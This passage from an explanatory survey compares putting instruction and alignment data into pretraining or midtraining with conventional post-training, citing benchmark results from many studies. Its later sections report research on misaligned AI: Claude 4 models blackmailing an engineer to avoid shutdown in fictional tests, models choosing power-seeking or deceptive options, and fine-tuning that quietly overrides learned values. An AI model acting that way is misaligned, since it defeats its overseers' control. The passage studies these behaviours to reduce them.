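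Each of the two experiments controls a single property of the text, such as its format or reading level. An assistant has to combine many behaviours, and the right combination depends on the request. Nudging and proxy-tuning can give a base model that combination because they use the output of a model that has already learned it through fine-tuning.

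## Pretraining on instructions from the start

Developers could also put instructions and responses into the pretraining data, so that the model learns to answer requests while it acquires its knowledge.

One argument for pretraining on instructions is that instruction datasets are tiny next to pretraining data, and many contain only a few thousand examples. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) argue in *FineInstructions* that fine-tuning on so little mainly teaches style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, while the model's knowledge comes from text that looks nothing like a user's request. They also think ordinary pretraining wastes computation, because a model trained on whole web pages also learns to predict their headers and footers. Turning the pages into questions with answers would keep the useful parts and make training resemble the model's later use. A model trained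 this way might need little or no fine-tuning.

### Adding questions to web pages

An earlier project kept ordinary pretraining text and added such data to it. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on existing datasets that pair passages with tasks about them, so that it could write tasks and answers for any text. They ran it on 40 million web texts, a fifth of their collection, and it generated about five short task-answer pairs for each, 200 million in all. They placed each set of pairs after its source text. Some training examples joined several texts with their pairs, so that the earlier pairs worked like examples in a prompt.

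The training itself was ordinary next-token prediction, with no masking of the instructions.

Before fine-tuning, the benefit of including instructions in pretraining was small. With the same number of training tokens, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model with 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 for one with 1.3 billion. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions of the smaller model on the same instruction data. Both started at about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options, but the version pretrained with instructions soon scored higher. This is evidence that early instruction data makes later fine-tuning more effective, though it comes from one small model and one test.

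The method also worked for specialised knowledge. Cheng and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-3-8B on biomedical abstracts and, separately, on financial news. Adding pairs about the documents raised the average score from 58.4 to 61.3 in biomedicine and from 72.0 to 74.7 in finance. The comparison models had also received general instruction data, so the gain came from the pairs about the documents.

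However, GPT-4 checked a sample of the responses and judged only 77.5% accurate in the general data and 69.8% in the financial data. Cheng and colleagues regard their method as a complement to post-training, not a substitute.

### How FineInstructions makes its data

Patel and colleagues went further and pretrained models on nothing but instructions and answers. They made the data in four steps:

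1. They collected about 21.5 million requests that people had written to chatbots, search engines and forums. A small model replaced the specific parts of each request with labelled blanks, which gave about 18 million templates.
2. Another model represented each document as vectors, and did the same for a description of the kind of document each template needs. A template became a candidate for a document if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was above 0.865. Separate vectors for different parts of a document helped the templates cover all of it.
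3. A third model filled in the blanks and found the passage that answered the request. At least 80% of the answer had to be text from the document. To save computation, the model wrote only the first and last few words of a passage, and a program copied the rest.
4. A judge model rated each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those with a 4 or a 5.

One template reads "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" The pipeline matched it with a post from a mailing list for insulin pump users, in which a member defends her decision not to floss five times a day. The resulting instruction was "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer, taken from another member's message quoted in the post, listed gum disease, dry mouth, tooth decay and tooth loss. It is relevant and comes from the document, spelling mistakes included, but it leaves out most of what diabetes does to the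 body because the document doesn't mention it.

The pipeline produced roughly 1.08 billion pairs from about 300 billion tokens of web text, using 4.3 million of the templates. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the pairs. About half of the pairs came from templates based on search questions, and only about 6% asked the model to perform a task, such as writing a critique, instead of supplying information. Mathematics made up 0.58% of the pairs and code 0.25%.

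### FineInstructions against ordinary pretraining

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on two collections of web text, one of about 23 billion tokens and one of about 300 billion. For each collection, they compared training on the original documents with training on the same number of tokens of converted data. Cheng and colleagues had used the smaller collection, so their pairs could serve as a comparison. Three conversions of the larger collection already existed. One rephrased the documents, one added varied questions and answers, and one (Nemotron-CC) combined several such methods.

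The main test, MixEval, takes questions from older benchmarks such as MMLU, and a judge model compares each response with a reference answer. MT-Bench-101 scores are out of 10. The last column gives the AlpacaEval win rate of FineInstructions against the model in that row:

| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens: original documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
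| 23 billion tokens: Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| 23 billion tokens: FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | – |
| 300 billion tokens: original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| 300 billion tokens: rephrased documents | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| 300 billion tokens: questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| 300 billion tokens: Nemotron-CC | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
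| 300 billion tokens: FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

FineInstructions did best on every measure. Patel and colleagues report relative gains on MixEval of 69% and 39% over ordinary pretraining, but those figures match runs without the judge's filtering. The gains calculated from the scores in the table are 78% and 38%.

The results on individual benchmarks suggest that the gain was not mainly in knowledge. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without answer options, the two models trained on 300 billion tokens scored almost the same, 20.4 with ordinary pretraining and 20.9 with FineInstructions. FineInstructions raised the score from 28.0 to 45.2 on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and from 13.6 to 38.0 on DROP, where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. After only 23 billion tokens, however, the TriviaQA scores were 3.2 with ordinary pretraining and 13.2 with FineInstructions,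 so the converted data may help a model learn facts from a small dataset.

A model with 300 million parameters trained on FineInstructions scored 31.9 on MixEval, nearly as high as the 33.0 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining. The small model is unlikely to know nearly as much as one more than 20 times its size, so scores on the test probably depend on skill at answering questions as well as knowledge. On open-ended requests, FineInstructions' advantage over ordinary pretraining shrank as the models grew, from a 65.1% win rate at 300 million parameters to 59.0% at 7 billion. At 7 billion, ordinary pretraining also did slightly better on MT-Bench-101 (4.4 against 4.3).

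### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

Patel and colleagues compared their models with conventionally pretrained models that had no fine-tuning, but not with the obvious alternative, ordinary pretraining followed by instruction fine-tuning. The results therefore favour converted data over raw documents, but they don't show whether a developer who uses converted data could skip fine-tuning without losing anything.

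In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B beat its own base model more than 97% of the time after fine-tuning on about a thousand examples. At 1.8 billion parameters, FineInstructions beat ordinary pretraining 64% of the time. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the models and the judging differed, and a judge may find it hard to choose between two small models that both answer badly. But the gap is large enough that it is risky to assume pretraining on a billion instruction pairs can replace fine-tuning on a thousand.

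Patel and colleagues concede that ordinary pretraining would probably do better on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Their models also tend to write long answers and give low probabilities to short ones. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities of answer options and so don't suit these models, so the team used judge models instead. None of their three benchmarks measures calibration or variety, so nobody knows whether a model trained only on instructions and answers would keep the strengths that critics value in base models.

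FineInstructions also depends on other developers' fine-tuning, even though a developer can use it without fine-tuning the final model. A fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the examples used to train the pipeline's smaller models, and the models that made the templates and the answers started as fine-tuned assistants.

### Instruction data in midtraining

Developers have mostly adopted a milder version of the idea, keeping raw text for the bulk of pretraining and adding instruction data in midtraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* cites studies in which making instructions about 1% of the training examples greatly reduced the need for later instruction fine-tuning. It also gives a reason to keep ordinary text in the mixture, since in earlier experiments models trained only on synthetic data made up more facts and did worse on tests of knowledge. FineInstructions may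 avoid some of this problem by copying most of each answer from a document.

Early instruction data helps with some later tasks but not others. Liu and colleagues midtrained very small models (70 million parameters) on a mixture containing 5% of the FLAN instruction collection, then fine-tuned them on particular tasks. Compared with midtraining on plain web text, this gave a slightly lower final loss on school mathematics (1.368 against 1.384) but a higher one on Python code (2.802 against 2.656). Midtraining on code gave the lowest loss on code, so the match between the midtraining data and the later task seems to matter more than the instruction format.

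The video platform Bilibili ran a cleaner test on a larger model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters and made two copies of it before the final phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls and the share of high-quality text goes up. One copy continued on natural text. The other received the same mixture plus 7% instruction data:

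| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

A small change to the data added more than 7 points on MMLU and more than doubled the mathematics score. The HellaSwag score fell, but in the pair of models that Bilibili released, the one with instruction data scored 18 points higher on HellaSwag. The drop is therefore not reliable evidence that instruction data makes a model worse at continuing ordinary text.

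Li and colleagues describe these gains as inflated benchmark scores, large enough to change the order of public rankings. They released a model without instruction data so that others could see the difference. They still fine-tuned their chat model on nearly 100,000 examples, then trained it with DPO on more than 100,000 preference pairs. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also describes using fine-tuning to teach a model to follow instructions, format its responses and use the chat template, even though the model had already practised reasoning in both pretraining and midtraining.

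### Better at the subject or better at the test

Training a model to answer questions may raise its test scores without adding to its knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers do it when they add instruction data to pretraining. It differs from cheating because the model trains on questions of the same kind as those in the test, not on the test questions themselves.

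To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, and similar practices, at about that time. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the level at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how far the newer models lead at equal computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

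Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, none of which came from the tests. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ shrank and was no longer statistically significant. For these tests, a fairly short round of fine-tuning made up for whatever the older models had missed in pretraining.

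The researchers could also separate knowledge from test skill by changing the question format. For example, a multiple-choice prompt might ask which planet is closest to the Sun and list four planets labelled A to D, and the model has to produce the right letter. A cloze prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which planet's name the model gives the highest probability. With cloze questions, the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared without any fine-tuning. On ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format, the newer models had no significant lead, but they gained a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models were better at choosing letters but did not necessarily know more.

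Small models can therefore have knowledge that a multiple-choice test misses. Older models needed about as much pretraining computation as Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, before they began to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed only about as much as Pythia-410M. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar delay within the training of a single model. The model could complete statements of fact after 70,000 training steps, but it needed 99,000 to become competent at multiple-choice questions and 868,000 for those with a negation.

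This probably explains much of the MMLU gain in the Bilibili experiment. It may also explain the ARC gain, because the team scored those questions both by the text of the options and by their letters, then reported the higher result. A model could therefore improve on ARC just by learning to choose letters.

The explanation is weaker for mathematics and programming, where the model has to write out a solution. Training on 600,000 problems gives the model practice in mathematics as well as in the test format, and there is no cloze version of GSM8K to separate the two effects. Patel and colleagues also object that earlier conversions of web text contained many benchmark-style questions, including multiple choice, yet improved MixEval scores much less than FineInstructions did. Practice with one test format therefore cannot fully explain the FineInstructions result, though a general habit of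 answering prompts might.

### Whether an early start lasts

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether later fine-tuning closes the gap, using harder material and far more of it. If fine-tuning always did, there would be little reason to change pretraining. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models at NVIDIA on a trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with reasoned answers, which came from a large, varied dataset for one model, a small, high-quality dataset for another, and both for the third. They then fine-tuned all four models and also trained two of them with reinforcement learning.

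These are the average scores of the model without early reasoning data and the model that had both datasets, after each stage. The fine-tuning data was the small high-quality set in both cases:

| Stage | No early reasoning data | Both datasets in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 29.9 | 51.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

The tests changed from stage to stage and were harder after fine-tuning, so scores are comparable within a row but not down a column. The lead was larger after fine-tuning than before it, and most of it remained after reinforcement learning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model with early exposure finished at 45.2 and the other at 12.3. Early exposure also helped with following instructions, although the data was mostly mathematics, code and science. After fine-tuning, the model with early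 exposure scored 49.8 on IFEval and the other scored 30.6. *Safety Mid-Training* reports a similar lasting advantage from adding safety data in midtraining.

Akter and colleagues also gave the model without early data twice as much fine-tuning data. Its average rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early data. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for what pretraining left out. This is a little too strong, because the models with early data were trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, probably much more than even the doubled fine-tuning set. A fair test would give both models the same total amount of reasoning data and vary only when they received it.

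Some of the lead may also come from damage to the model without early data. Before fine-tuning, the two models were about 7 points apart on the average of MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. After reinforcement learning, they were 32 points apart on MMLU alone, where the model without early data scored 41.1. It seems unlikely that this model had never learned so much basic knowledge. Long reasoned answers may have been so unfamiliar to it that training on them disrupted abilities it already had. If so, early exposure would reduce the alignment tax.

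This result probably differs from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' because the models had to learn different things. Choosing a letter from a list takes little practice, so a model can learn it late in training. Long chains of reasoning take much more, and a model that has seen them throughout pretraining benefits more from fine-tuning.

The choice of fine-tuning data still mattered almost as much as early exposure. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small high-quality set and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the large varied one. On IFEval, however, they scored higher with the large set (54.6) than with the small one (43.6). The developers therefore still had to decide during fine-tuning how far to favour reasoning over following instructions.

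## Putting preferences and values into pretraining

Instruction data teaches a model to respond to requests. Developers also want the responses to be acceptable, for example free of insults and private addresses. They usually leave this to post-training, but some researchers want to start during pretraining.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early argument for putting preferences into pretraining. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate whatever is on the web, including falsehoods, offensive comments, personal data and buggy code. Fine-tuning then has to undo part of what the model has learned, and it is hard to make large models forget. Earlier research had found that heavily filtering out bad text weakens a model and can make it less robust, so Korbak and colleagues looked for a way to let the model learn from bad text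 without imitating it.

### Conditional training

The method that worked best in their experiments was conditional training, which has four steps:

1. A program scores each sentence of the training text, or each line if the text is code.
2. The developers put a "good" tag in front of every segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest.
3. The model trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
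4. At run time, the prompt starts with the "good" tag.

If the segments are x₁, x₂ and so on, and their tags are c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is

−log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

The model therefore learns what both good and bad text look like, and the tag selects which kind it produces. Suppose 10 out of 100 continuations of some sentence are insults. An ordinary model learns to produce an insult 10% of the time. If the scoring program catches 9 of the 10, the continuations tagged "good" are the 90 harmless ones and the one insult the scoring program missed, so a model given the "good" tag still produces an insult about 1% of the time.

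Despite the paper's title, the scores came from automatic tools, which stood in for human judgement on three tasks:

- Offensive text. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
- Personal data. A detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
- Code style. A checker counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python.

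The models were very small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of a model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The models did about as well as ordinary ones at understanding passages and classifying text, but worse at programming, and their writing was slightly less varied.

Korbak and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning by taking ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and using the scores only for the rest. On personal data, where lower is better, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model that got feedback only for the last half and 0.0023 for the one that got it only for the last tenth. The researchers also had another language model write prompts to extract personal data and improve them over ten rounds. The model with tags throughout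 leaked as much only after all ten rounds as a fine-tuned model did after one.

Even a tenth of the training budget is a lot for fine-tuning, so the comparison was generous to fine-tuning in that respect. But the model with tags from the start also saw two to ten times as much tagged text, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of early feedback from the benefit of more feedback. The comparison also covered only supervised fine-tuning, because Korbak and colleagues left out their reinforcement learning results, which were not competitive. Most importantly for the question of replacing fine-tuning, the models only continued text, and nobody tested whether they could follow an instruction. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), presents such techniques as complementary to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

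### From tags to rewritten text

Later researchers combined tagging with other changes to the data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger or the history behind it. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why the request was wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. At run time, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the warning tag.

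All the models then went through instruction fine-tuning that included safety examples, after which they all refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again, on school mathematics problems with nothing harmful in them:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
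| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen the kind of text it needed to handle. When Maini and colleagues added the warning tags only during instruction fine-tuning, about 30% of the harmful requests succeeded. The early data therefore made the later safety training harder to erase, which is different from making that training unnecessary.

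The best time to introduce safety interventions can depend on how the model generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same data at different points, training on safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were usually those that started on the new data after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With the search that avoids the warning tag, an immediate start was best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Average scores on ability tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, with no sign that starting earlier lowered them.

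### Documents about how AI behaves

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on systems that deceive their developers. A model trained on this writing and then told it is an AI may act like the AIs it describes. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of developers or users.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, use texts about AI safety to write 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models generated thousands of documents,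 such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1% of one model's training data.

These are the percentages of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
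| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9 | 6 |

The second column matters because the researchers generated the documents from the questions in the first column, which makes the first test much easier to pass. The improvement carried over to questions for which they had generated no documents, but the harm from the bad documents did not.

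All the models then went through the same instruction fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model pretrained with the good documents chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model pretrained with documents about AI behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target.

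Adding the documents late gave most of the benefit. After post-training, a model that saw the good documents throughout had a misalignment rate of 13.2%. The rate was 15.2% for a model that saw about a tenth as many of these documents, only in a short extra stage after midtraining. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model without paying for a new pretraining run.

The questions are still a limited test because they ask a model to pick one of two written options, and a model that picks the right one may act differently when it has tools and a long task. The safety data in post-training also dealt mainly with harmful requests from users, while the questions dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI. Safety training on those risks might have narrowed the gap.

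### Is a loss of 2 to 4 points small?

Tice and colleagues report that the good documents lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they call this a minimal "safety tax", their term for the alignment tax. These are the scores after post-training:

| Test | Ordinary data | Good documents throughout | Good documents only in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
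| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 |

Some benchmarks had large losses that the average does not show. When the documents were in the data throughout training, ARC Easy and PIQA scores each fell by 11 points. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 16 points to 5. Inserting the documents late avoided most of the ARC loss but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. The instruction-following score did not change.

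Some of this may be chance, because the team could do only one training run for each mixture. They also point out that the developers of the ordinary web text had tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. But the documents made up only about 1% of the data, and a drop of 2 to 4 points is large for so small a change, since developers work hard for gains of that size. The drop would be worth accepting if the questions predicted how a model acts in serious situations, but whether they do is the least certain part of the study.

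### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents under conditions closer to commercial practice. "Alignment midtraining" means training a base model, before instruction fine-tuning, on ordinary-looking documents about how an AI should behave. The researchers, again led by Korbak, trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of good documents and another on as many tokens of bad ones. They then taught both models to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions, but gave them no safety training.

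On the multiple-choice questions, the model with the good documents still did best and the one with the bad documents worst, though the differences were smaller than before. In chat tests, both models did as well as or better than a model with neither set, and there was little consistent difference between them. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models averaged about the same. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved. The researchers tried only one kind of document and mixed in no other data, so a different choice of data might work better.

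### Documents that explain the reasons

Anthropic's recipe used different documents and had better results. In *agentic misalignment* tests, which put a model with access to tools in a fictional dilemma, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI in dramatic stories.

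They therefore trained base models on two kinds of generated text. The first was documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The second was stories about AI characters who act well, with narration explaining their reasons. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. They then briefly fine-tuned the models on chats. With a large, carefully made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

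Ordinary documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same material written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, while chat data mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. To test whether the effect survives further training, they took several versions of a small Claude model, trained with and without the documents, and gave each the same reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The versions trained with the documents still did better afterwards.

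Explanations also helped during fine-tuning. Training on answers in which the assistant resists a temptation like those in the tests lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of chats in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma.

Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it still fine-tunes its models on chats and trains them with reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training". They do not expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

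### When later training points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when later training is ambiguous, incomplete or slightly wrong. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose in two ways:

- By the Charter, a set of rules about fairness. A crew must have the right skills and must not have sailed too often that week. Among the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year comes first. Price plays no part.
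- By profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew.

The researchers trained base models of up to 110 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with documents about clerks who follow one of these motives. They then applied standard instruction fine-tuning and finally trained the models on 8,192 examples of the task. In the ambiguous version of these examples, the cheapest crew was always the correct choice under the Charter, so the right answers fitted both motives. In the test, the two motives led to different choices of crew.

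The largest model, after 190 million tokens of midtraining, gave these results:

| Motive in midtraining | Final examples | Choices that followed the midtrained motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the Charter | 46% |

Midtraining thus decided how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, but 164 examples that favoured the other motive, containing fewer than 100,000 tokens in total, were enough to reverse the Charter result. The reversal is understandable because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so only these 164 favoured either one. It is still a concern for developers, whose fine-tuning data is likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong behaviour. The change was also hard to notice in conversation, because the model still recited the Charter and endorsed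 it about as often as before, even though it now chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that were described in midtraining but not demonstrated in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven rules. On the other two, midtraining raised the success rate from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these two rules from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

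The type of later training mattered too. In another model, Charter documents raised the rate of Charter choices by 34 points when followed by supervised examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

These findings do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's. The reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues found, too, that midtraining helps when later training supports it. They also warn that their methods come from public descriptions and may not match what leading AI companies do. Their instruction fine-tuning was deliberately short, most results come from a single run, and choosing crews is much simpler than the situations that worry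 safety researchers.

Values can also fade when later training has nothing to do with them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The comparison was also uneven, since the documents supplied about 5.1 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million.

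### Why fine-tuning remains

Almost all of these experiments kept a fine-tuning stage. Maini et al., Sam et al. and Tice et al. each tested their base models before fine-tuning them to follow instructions. The exceptions are the 2023 work on conditional training and, it seems, one other experiment.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a model that has already been through post-training to guide the pretraining of a new one. The method splits a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The post-trained model rewrites those tokens to make them safer or better written. It also judges the original, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts, and the new model learns from those judgments. Early on, the new model learns mostly from the original and rewritten text, because its own attempts are poor. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model,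 the method achieved relative improvements of 36.2% in factual accuracy and 18.5% in safety over ordinary continued pretraining.

Tan and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the new model afterward in this experiment. But its task is still to continue a document, as it was for Korbak and colleagues, so neither experiment shows that a model can become an assistant without fine-tuning. The Meta method also needs a finished assistant to do the rewriting and judging.

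Values learned early can change what a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use this effect deliberately, with a method descended from conditional training. They invented a tag and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when the tag is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the tag in the prompt. Without the tag, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions on those subjects, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. It kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

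The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method skips the special midtraining and states in the fine-tuning prompt that the assistant gives harmful advice on purpose. It did better on those subjects and about as well on broader tests of misalignment. Changing the fine-tuning data can therefore work as well as making a change earlier in training, even when the aim is to control what a model learns from fine-tuning.

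## The case for keeping post-training

Developers who put instructions or values into earlier training still finish with post-training. Its defenders say that much of a model's usable skill now comes from this stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, credits pretraining with most of a model's knowledge but says post-training can add abilities as well as draw them out. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an assistant, calls fine-tuning "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". Both descriptions conflict with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was more plausible when models received less post-training.

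### Growth since InstructGPT

Post-training can now involve as much data as all of GPT-3's pretraining did. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's pretraining, with example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on 9 million examples, whose responses totaled 27 billion tokens. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) reports that fine-tuning datasets have grown from millions of tokens in InstructGPT's time to as many as hundreds of billions. Reinforcement learning can add hundreds of billions more.

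Pretraining has grown too, however, so the amount of fine-tuning data has increased far more than its share relative to pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 330 billion. Its fine-tuning data therefore equals about 2% of its pretraining data, close to the limit OpenAI gave for InstructGPT, though this figure leaves out reinforcement learning.

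Neither figure shows what a model learns in post-training. Comparing assistants that share a base model is more informative.

### Three assistants from one base model

Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters. Its developer had already released an assistant made from it, and another team had used it to make INTELLECT-3. Chang and colleagues tested all three assistants in the same way:

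| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (developer's version) | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (exact constraints) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| Multi-challenge (instructions over several turns) | 36.0 | 36.5 | 65.8 |
| Tau2-Telecom (customer service with tools) | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
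| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing (win rate) | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |

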